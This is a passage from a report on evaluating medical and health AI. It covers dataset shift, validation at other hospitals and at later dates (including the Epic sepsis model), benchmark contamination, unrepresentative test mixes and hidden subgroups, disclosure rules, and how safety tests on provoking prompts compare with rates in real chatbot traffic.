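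In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) developed a method that uses unlabelled images to identify whether a shift is a change in prevalence, a change in the images, or both. They showed that it worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

Concept shift can't be detected from unlabelled data, because the correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates this with two artificial datasets. Both have the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the outcome is $x_1^2x_2$ in one and $x_1x_2^2$ in the other, plus some noise. Statistical tests found no difference in the distribution of the inputs or even of the outcomes, yet a model that had learned one rule would often be wrong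 under the other. The only remedy is to find the correct answers for some new cases. Castro and colleagues similarly conclude that when a disease looks different in a new population, analysts can't correct for the difference without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.

### Tests at other hospitals

*External validation* means testing a system at an institution that supplied none of its training data. In an early and influential test, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They then measured each model's AUC, which shows how well the model ranks patients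 with pneumonia above patients without it.

| Training data | New patients from the training source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The 0.931 was high mostly because the test pooled images from both hospitals. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another model could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. When tested on each hospital separately, the model trained on both scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

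Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When the rates differed about tenfold, it did better on the training hospitals' patients but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the model had learned to use the hospital as a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia. But the comparisons with Indiana are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The single-hospital models' small drops in Indiana could be due to chance, or the true drops could be larger.

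These models are long out of date, but later reviews found the same tendency in other systems. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 86 algorithms from studies published between 2015 and early 2021. Performance was lower on external data for 70 of them (81%). It fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No study characteristic predicted the size of the drop, so a buyer could not have estimated it from a study's design.

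The external test sets were also selected. Yu and colleagues warn that a higher score on external data may mean that the data leaked into training or were unrepresentative. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, describes one external set, a public collection of breast ultrasound images, that contained very straightforward cases. Testing at another hospital therefore does not guarantee a realistic case mix.

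More recent studies report smaller drops in performance, but there are few of them. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies from 2022 to 2025 that met their criteria, with a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. A small average drop can hide a large change in false alarms. One program for finding neck fractures on CT scans had about the same sensitivity in the original test (85%) and the external one (86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70% among older trauma patients. In an emergency department where 5% of such patients have a fracture, the share of alarms that are true would fall from 43% to 13%.

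### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to much of the US hospital market, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about 12% of the alerts were correct.

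Much of the gap came from how each analysis defined a correct prediction. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had already acted. Under Epic's definition, a model scores better if it recognises patients whose doctors have just started treating them, but an alert at that point is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

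Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in external tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The figure of 0.63 lies within that range, so it was not an outlier, but other hospitals could not assume they would get the same result.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed some of the earlier criticisms. It used a more flexible type of model, and each hospital could tune it on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital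 encounters at four US health systems. The new version performed better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
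| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The alert threshold does not transfer between hospitals. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients, perhaps far fewer, and Emory's results would not show this. Wong and colleagues suggest that case mix explains part of the variation between hospitals. The model did better where more sepsis began before or soon after arrival, and sepsis that develops later in a stay is more complex and harder to predict.

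The exclusions also matter for a safety claim. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients could not have received a usable warning. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to 0.70 × 60% = 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

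Results also depend on what the evaluators count as a case. In the table, each case is a whole hospital encounter, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If evaluators count each score as a case and test whether it predicts sepsis within 12 hours, the AUC falls to between 0.75 and 0.85, and staff would have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one true alert.

The study followed consecutive patients after each site had switched to the new version, so it is good evidence about actual use. But an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis the researchers used. The alert could therefore help a patient meet that definition, and the prediction would count as correct. Rates of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. Every site had also tuned the model on its own patients,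 so the results don't show how it would perform at a hospital that skipped this step.

Some sepsis models transfer well. Researchers tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke University Hospital, on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in another health system, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes its performance across health systems as strong but says such results are still uncommon.

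### The same hospital, later

*Temporal validation* tests a system on later patients from the same institution. The results range from almost no loss to near-total failure.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals published in 2026, trained a separate model on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUC, 0.881. The age of the training data therefore made little difference to how well a model ranked patients by their risk of dying.

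*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* had the opposite result. Its model predicted which infections would resist all available antibiotics. The AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.924 when the researchers trained and tested on different parts of the 2020–2023 data, but 0.586 on infections from 2024. The share of infections that were resistant had also halved, from 76% to 38%.

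The drop in prevalence can't explain the drop in AUC. The AUC measures how often the model scores a random resistant infection above a random non-resistant one, so it stays the same if only their proportions change. Either the infections themselves had changed, or the original 0.924 was too optimistic. The 2024 test had only 60 infections, so its confidence interval is wide, from 0.47 to 0.70. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but even 0.70 is far below 0.924.

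The AUC can also stay high while the predicted risks become misleading. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 later patients whose recorded characteristics were similar to the original group's. The AUC was still 0.88, but the model overestimated risk on average, and its predictions were too extreme. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. That is enough to decide which patient a nurse sees first, but a hospital that acts whenever the predicted risk passes 50% also needs the risks to be accurate.

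Temporal validation can also miss changes that the system itself causes. *Validation is not enough* argues that once a hospital adopts a system, staff alter their workflows and record-keeping, which changes the care around it. A test on last year's records can't include those changes if nobody was using the system then.

### Whether a better score in one place means a better score elsewhere

Model rankings might transfer to a new setting even if error rates don't. Many machine-learning researchers believe in *accuracy on the line*, the idea that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also tend to have higher accuracy on other data. On this view, a hospital could pick the model with the best published results and expect it to be the best locally too, even if all the models did somewhat worse there than in the published results.

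The pneumonia models fit this pattern. They ranked in the same order in Indiana as on patients from their own training hospitals. But the model trained on both hospitals led the Mount Sinai model by 0.129 on those patients and by only 0.059 in Indiana, where there were so few pneumonia cases that even the order is uncertain.

Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo dispute the general claim. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they argue that the pattern appears on many standard benchmarks because misleading clues in the training data do no harm in the benchmarks' new settings. Their main example is a set of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. Many of the patients with the condition had already received a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead.

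Suppose 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung in a test set already have a chest tube. One model relies on the tube and detects 95% of cases with a tube but only 30% of cases without one, so it detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82% overall. A second model ignores tubes and detects 75% of both groups. The first model scores seven points higher on this test set. But in an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patients yet, the first model detects 30% of cases and the second detects 75%.

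Salaudeen and Koyejo found that many datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, show accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original data also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted data. They consider such datasets unsuitable for testing whether a model can cope with misleading clues. They also warn against averaging results over datasets, since the average can hide those where this relation fails. If the relation holds in nine datasets and reverses in the tenth, the average will still look reassuring, but it would mislead a hospital whose patients resemble those in the tenth.

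The recommendation to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line makes sense for finding models that rely on false clues, but it is also a way of selecting cases. A benchmark chosen because the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy breaks there shows that it can break, but doesn't show how often it breaks where people will use a model. It is more useful for a particular hospital to ask whether something in the test images, like the chest tube, will be missing or mean something different there.

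### Keeping only recent cases

The evidence on shift favours test cases that are as recent as possible. Builders of general AI tests also want recent cases to avoid what researchers call *contamination*. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the questions and answers of a published test. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit for a case it might not have solved otherwise. The test error rate is then lower than the error rate to expect in deployment, because future users' cases are never in the training data.

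A *live benchmark* deals with contamination by continually adding new cases. LiveCodeBench, a 2024 coding benchmark, collects problems from programming contests on sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder and records when each was released. An evaluator can then score a model only on problems released after its training data ended. Contest problems suit this approach because they arrive regularly and a program can check a solution within seconds. But they are fully specified puzzles, while much of a programmer's work is changing existing code, and filtering by date doesn't correct for that difference.

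Keeping only recent cases has greater drawbacks in medicine. The mix of illnesses changes with the season and with outbreaks, so a test built from one winter's cases may include too many cases of influenza. A short window also yields few cases, as in the test on 60 infections.

Some cases can't be labelled correctly until time has passed. The Norwegian breast-screening software, for example, did much worse on interval cancers than on cancers that screening had found. A test set built from last month's mammograms would contain almost no known interval cancers, because doctors wouldn't have diagnosed them yet, so the recency filter would make the software look better than it is.

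Reference answers for recent cases can also be less settled, which usually makes a system look worse. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of cases, and doctors will later revise 1% of the diagnoses in an old test set but 6% of those in a new one. Graders using the first diagnosis will mark the system wrong on nearly all the revised cases if it gives the eventual diagnosis as often there as elsewhere. It would appear to err on about 11% of the old cases and 15% of the new ones. These rates would be lower if the system tended to make the same mistakes as the doctors.

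### Lost memorisation or changed content

When a model does worse on new cases than on old ones, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Comparing models whose training data end at different times can help separate these explanations. A model whose training data end before either set was published can't have memorised either one, so if it also does worse on the new cases, they are probably harder.

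| | Correct on 2024 cases | Correct on 2026 cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on data up to 2023 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Model trained on data up to 2025 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

The first model's five-point drop must come from the cases themselves. If the change in content also lowers the second model's score by five points, the other ten points of its drop come from having seen data from 2024 and 2025. Doctors who haven't read the cases could serve as the comparison instead of an older model.

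Memorisation may not explain all ten of those points, however. The second model may have learned about a drug approved in 2024 without seeing the test cases, and it would know less about one approved in 2026. That gap in knowledge would affect a user in 2026, so a tester should not remove it from the estimate. To isolate memorisation, testers can write new cases about the same drugs and diseases but with different details and answers. A model that learned the medicine should do about as well on these as on the old cases, while one that only memorised the old cases will do worse.

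### When the patient's own case report is in the database

Filtering by training date does not help if a system can look up the answer during the test. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured this effect in programs that diagnose rare diseases. The programs compare a patient's symptoms with the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a public database that lists the symptoms of each disease and cites a source for each entry. Researchers usually test the programs on patients described in published case reports, and HPO's curators add symptoms from the same reports. A program can then diagnose a patient by matching the symptoms with a list partly copied from that patient's own report.

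Ahmed and colleagues followed 6,503 cases through six HPO releases from 2021 to 2026. For 3,288, they could identify the last release before HPO cited the case report and the first release that cited it. They reserved 991 cases from 154 publications for the main analysis. Keeping each patient's list of symptoms the same, they ran the diagnosis with both releases, then repeated it after deleting every entry that cited the report.

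The measure was the *mean reciprocal rank*. A case scores 1 if the correct disease comes first in the program's list, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes tenth.

| | Before HPO cited the report | After HPO cited the report |
|---|---|---|
| Full database | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Without entries citing the report | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The report's entries therefore added 0.79 in the later release (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.84). They improved the result in 974 of the 991 cases and worsened it in none. Two other programs showed the same pattern. General growth of the database doesn't explain the gain, because cases improved by only 0.002 over the same period when HPO had not newly cited their reports.

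Deleting the report's entries should undo their effect, but two things may explain the fall from 0.26 to 0.05. The later release contained more information about competing diseases, and the researchers deleted entries even when another publication also supported them, which left the correct disease with less evidence than it should have had. In a separate analysis, they deleted only entries that cited no other source, and the effect was 0.37. That analysis used a somewhat different set of cases, so the narrower deletion may not account for the whole difference.

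Of the three scores, 0.26 is probably the best guide to how the program would do on a new patient, whose case nobody has published. The 0.84 is far too high, and the 0.05 is too low because of the extra deletions. The 0.26 may also be too low for a patient seen today, because the database now includes information from other people with the same disease. The study included only cases whose reports entered the database during those years, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in other medical tests.

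Ahmed and colleagues recommend that a test of how well a program would have diagnosed past patients use only what was known at the time. For a test of how well it can diagnose new patients, they don't object to current knowledge but recommend excluding the published report on each patient. The same precaution makes sense for a chatbot that can search the web, because it may find the report, with the diagnosis in its title, even if the case is newer than its training data.

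## Missing groups, equal quotas and what test reports disclose

Recent cases from the right hospital can still come in the wrong proportions. Some kinds of case may be missing because the source didn't contain them or nobody looked for them. Others may be far more common in the test than in actual use because the test's builder set equal quotas to measure each kind equally well. A tester can correct for equal quotas afterwards, but not for a missing group.

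Suppose a health chatbot receives three kinds of question:

| | Error rate | Share in use | Equal quotas | No emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2% | 80% | 33% | 84% |
| Medication questions | 10% | 15% | 33% | 16% |
| Emergencies | 30% | 5% | 33% | 0% |
| Overall error rate | | 4.6% | 14% | 3.3% |

The quota test gives an overall error rate three times too high. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of actual use corrects this, as it did for the half-and-half test at the start of the report, and gives 4.6%. With 300 questions, this estimate would be about as precise as one from a random sample, and the test would include 100 emergencies instead of about 15.

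If a test includes no emergencies, no weighting of its results can estimate the chatbot's error rate on them. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 3.1%, if the chatbot handles every emergency correctly, to 8.1%, if it gets them all wrong. The test's 3.3% is near the bottom of that range and is right only if the chatbot's error rate is the same on emergencies as on other cases.

NOHARM's ten cases per specialty are a quota of this kind. Anyone who knew how many consultations each specialty receives could correct for the quota by reweighting the results, but this would not correct for the other steps in selecting the cases.

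### A quota that multiplied emergencies fivefold

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used quotas in a study of rubrics, the lists of criteria that many medical benchmarks use to grade a chatbot's answers. They planted a clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in each answer and checked whether the score fell. Some of their questions came from LiveMedBench, a collection of real cases from the internet, which had 2,666 cases in English on five themes.

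The researchers wanted 550 cases with equal numbers from each theme, but there were only 84 emergency referrals. They took all 84 and made up the shortfall from the other themes. This raised the share of emergency referrals from 3.1% of the pool to 15.3% of the sample. Other cases had, on average, about an 18% chance of being chosen.

The quota changes the overall result by the change in share, about 12 points, times the difference between the error rates. If rubrics missed the planted error in 30% of emergency referrals and 60% of other cases (both hypothetical), the quota would move the overall miss rate from 59% to 55%. The shift is modest despite the fivefold change in share because emergency referrals are still a small part of the sample.

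Farrow and colleagues state that they oversampled on purpose, so a reader with results for each theme could correct for it. A later step is harder to correct for. They added 35 cases, then dropped 64 of the 585 because the original answers had scored so low that a planted error couldn't lower the score further. Dropping them made sense for their question, but it selected cases by score, so correcting for the themes would no longer be enough.

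### What six health benchmarks leave out

Missing groups are harder to notice than quotas, because a test builder who forgot a group won't mention it. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, all at Apple, looked for missing groups in six public benchmarks of consumer health questions. They removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707.

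GPT-5.2 tagged most of the queries on 16 features, including the person's age group, the medical topic, what the person wanted to know and how urgent or serious the matter was. Simple rules tagged the rest, which were synthetic cases built around data from fitness trackers. (The rules labelled all 1,750 fitness prompts as involving obesity, so the researchers discarded the medical conditions they had assigned.)

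To check the tags, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 tag 4,967 queries from the HealthBench benchmark. Its tags matched GPT-5.2's 90% of the time. Two physicians then reviewed 80 of these queries, half chosen because the models had disagreed, and judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's tags reasonable. This standard is lenient, since a physician might accept a tag they would not have chosen. Both checks covered only HealthBench, which supplied a fifth of all queries. Even so, tagging errors are unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

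Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the queries, while chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Prevention accounted for 2.7% of queries and 23% of visits. New symptoms accounted for about 24% of both. Only 4.6% of queries involved people over 65, and 6.4% involved children. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of queries, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Malaria came up 39 times and tuberculosis 25 times. Suicidal ideation appeared in 73 queries and self-harm in 36, together less than 0.7% of the queries.

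These are averages over very different collections, as the study's own counts show:

| | Queries | Chronic disease | Prevention | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions (two benchmarks) | 6,663 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Posts to a medical forum | 5,081 | 11.0% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| HealthBench | 3,692 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| Synthetic fitness-tracker cases (two benchmarks) | 3,271 | 0% | 0% | 20.1% |
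| All six | 18,707 | 5.5% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

For a developer who tests only on HealthBench, the share of prevention questions is nearly three times the pooled share. The share of older-adult queries depends even more on the pooling, because 659 of the 861 come from the fitness-tracker cases. Without those cases, the share is 1.3%.

The age figures are also hard to compare with doctors' visits, because a doctor knows every patient's age. Most of the other queries were tagged "adult (age unspecified)", which is the tag a 75-year-old's query would get if it asked whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning age. The 4.6% therefore covers only queries that reveal old age, and older people may have written some of the others. It still means that the benchmarks rarely test whether a chatbot takes old age into account when a query reveals it.

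### Whether doctors' visits are the right comparison

People use chatbots and doctors for different things. A chatbot can't give a vaccine or renew a prescription, and someone with diabetes may see a doctor every few months without asking a chatbot anything. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the visit data are only an approximate comparison. Data on what people ask chatbots would be a better one.

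Two studies provide some of that information. *How people use Copilot for Health* covers more than 500,000 conversations that people had with Microsoft's chatbot in January 2026. About 40% were requests for general information, and nearly one in five were about personal symptoms or conditions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations donated by 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. General information made up 28% to 49% of these conversations, depending on the country.

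The purpose of 29% of the benchmark queries was to learn about health topics, so by this comparison the benchmarks don't have too many general questions. They may still have too few questions about managing a disease. Questions about conditions and their care made up 12% to 16% of the donated conversations, two to three times the benchmarks' 5.5% for chronic disease. The categories don't match exactly, but this gap is much smaller than the sevenfold gap with doctors' visits.

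There is also no single correct mix. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 17% of health conversations in Brazil and 2% in Nigeria, so a benchmark that matched one country would be wrong for the other. The volunteers came from a crowdsourcing website and don't represent their countries.

The Apple study shows where evidence is missing, not that models do worse there. Rajkomar and colleagues say so themselves, and they compare their proposal to the rules for clinical trials, which require researchers to report who took part but not to prove that other people would have done worse.

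The donated conversations give some reason to expect worse performance. An AI judge rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general information. If the rates were 40% and 10%, the overall rate would be 14.5% in a test where 15% of conversations were about symptoms or conditions, and 19% in a test where 30% were. But no clinician checked the ratings, and each conversation received the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to count as high-risk.

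For suicidal ideation and self-harm, the small number of cases is a bigger problem than their share. The study has no figure for how often chatbot users raise these subjects, so their 0.7% share isn't necessarily too low. But 62 of the 73 queries about suicidal ideation were forum posts, and only nine came from HealthBench, the one benchmark with many back-and-forth conversations. A chatbot that mishandled a quarter of such queries would still have about a 7.5% chance of handling all nine well. The nine cases could be reweighted, but the result would still be too imprecise to be very informative.

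### Good averages that hide a failing group

A test can also contain a group that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised groups of cases. If a system fails on a small unrecognised group, its average score may still look good.

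"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" measured the chest-tube problem from the discussion of dataset shift. A model that looked for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist sorted the test images and found that 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. The AUC was 0.94 for those patients and 0.77 for the rest. The patients without a tube are the ones a warning could help, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

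The researchers found a similar gap in a system that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, but they accounted for about four of the roughly 12 that the system missed. With so few cases, the true miss rate for subtle fractures could be from about 3% to 25%.

Not every hidden group matters for safety. A third model, which separated normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints, had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this lower performance is unlikely to affect patients, since the disease is rarely unexpected or urgent.

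They describe three ways to find hidden groups:

- An expert can list the important groups in advance and label every test case. This is slow and misses any group the expert doesn't think of.
- A reviewer can look through the system's mistakes for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest tubes. A rare group may not produce enough mistakes to notice.
- Software can group cases that look similar to the model and compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of patients in the high-error group had a tube, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known groups.

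Once someone has labelled a hidden group, a tester can measure and reweight it like any other. Breaking results down by age and sex, which hospitals usually record, does not replace that labelling. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures don't always follow the categories developers have on file. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that subtle differences in how a machine took the image can cause errors without appearing in any record. Software that groups similar cases may also miss these differences, because a model learns in training to ignore them.

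In chatbot tests, something a user said weeks ago may place them in the hidden group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the AI judge rate the donated conversations again with a profile of what each user had revealed earlier. The judge now rated about one in four of the conversations it had considered safe as unsafe for that user. Fitness advice went from one of the safest categories to one of the riskiest, because exercise that suits most people can harm someone who has recently had an operation. Part of the increase could come from the method, since a judge that has just read a list of someone's health problems may be more likely to rate a conversation unsafe.

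Sometimes testers know the groups but still average over them. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that outlines surgical instruments on video. A simple average over all frames hid much lower accuracy in the two most important and complex phases of the operation. The paper's review of published papers found that this and other testing mistakes were widespread.

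### What researchers and companies have to disclose

To reweight a test, a reader needs the error rate for each kind of case, the share of each kind in actual use, and the number of test cases of each kind, which shows how far to trust each rate. Several checklists and laws cover some of this information.

STARD is a checklist for published studies of diagnostic accuracy. The 2015 version calls for researchers to report how they identified their patients and whether they enrolled them consecutively, at random or by convenience. It also covers how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other conditions the rest had, which would let a reader spot spectrum bias. Sounderajah and colleagues published the AI version, STARD-AI, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, with 18 new or modified items on matters such as datasets and fairness. STARD-AI has no legal force, though journals can require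 it.

Korevaar and colleagues (2015) checked 112 studies published in 2012 and found that they reported an average of 15.3 of the 25 items in the original STARD, up from 11.9 in 2000.

**QUADAS.** Systematic reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge the studies they include. For patient selection, they check whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design and avoided inappropriate exclusions, and whether the patients match those the review is about. Like STARD, QUADAS-2 is voluntary. In 2021 Sounderajah and colleagues announced an AI version, QUADAS-AI, because the existing tool didn't cover sources of bias specific to AI studies.

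Jayakumar and colleagues (2022) examined 50 systematic reviews of diagnostic AI, of which only 27 used QUADAS-2. Those 27 reviews rated 243 of 423 studies (57%) as having a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, more than in any other section of QUADAS-2. "Unclear" usually means that the study didn't report enough to tell, so some of these studies may have chosen their patients well.

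Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a profile of its queries. It would cover their topics, what people wanted, how much background they gave, how complex and risky the cases were, and whether they included data such as test results. The researchers have released free software that produces one. A profile would solve only part of the problem. It would show that a benchmark has almost no questions about malaria, but a reader would still need error rates for each group and each group's share of actual use.

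*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models. The draft tells evaluators to define what they want to measure and then choose benchmarks that fit. Adoption is voluntary, so an AI company can ignore the guide without penalty, and because it is a draft, it doesn't give auditors a settled standard to check against.

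The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI medical devices in January 2025. The draft recommends that companies explain where their test data came from, show that the data represent the intended patients, and report results for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that leaves out this information risks delay, because the agency can ask for it before authorising the device.

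Much of this information is not public. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, read the public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 59 didn't give the number of test cases, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) looked at 692 devices and found that 81.6% of the summaries omitted the patients' ages and only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. The agency may have seen more than it published, so these audits measure what a hospital can find out, not what the companies tested. Both audits predate the 2025 draft.

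**Article 10 of the EU AI Act** is the only one of the six that will be binding law. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Their training and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the places and settings where people will use the system, and providers must identify gaps in it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

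These duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of compliance to audit. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, a group that included medical devices when the Act passed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

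The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative". A strict reading could discourage quotas, because a test in which a third of the questions are emergencies doesn't resemble normal use. But that test measures emergencies far better than a proportional one, and reweighting its results also gives the right overall rate. The Act allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirement, so a provider could probably submit a quota test alongside a random sample.

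Article 10 also doesn't require providers to publish their test data. Providers must describe the data in technical documentation, which regulators can demand. Buyers get the instructions for use, which have to cover the test data only where appropriate. A hospital that wants to reweight the results for its own patients may still have to ask the provider for the error rate in each group.

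## Safety tests on provoking prompts compared with samples of real traffic

A company with a popular chatbot has a record of what people ask, which the builders of health benchmarks lacked. But most safety tests before a release do not use a representative sample of that record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, lists the usual sources of test prompts. Developers write some prompts by hand, generate others with models, and reuse real conversations chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

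OpenAI built its Challenging Prompts around conversations in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It reports the results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and warns there that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI still used tests of this kind for its September 2026 model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

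Tests on provoking prompts are useful for finding and fixing known failures. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed extremist content in about 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, so a developer would need more than two million random conversations to find 100 examples. After incidents with a model built to work for long periods, OpenAI turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Hard prompts also leave room to measure progress, which is why the commentator Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, approves of OpenAI building tests around the hardest cases.

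Like other stress tests, safety tests on provoking prompts don't show well how often a behavior will occur. The table uses figures from Williams and colleagues to compare GPT-5.4's results on the Challenging Prompts with its rates in ChatGPT and with the forecasts from their alternative method, deployment simulation.

| | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation, per 100,000 replies | Real rate, per 100,000 replies |
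|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The failure rate on the selected prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. For extremism it was lower than the real rate, because the model passed every test prompt. No single correction factor could convert the first column into the last. The test also ranked violence above sexual content, although sexual content failures were eight times as common in real use.

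### How deployment simulation works

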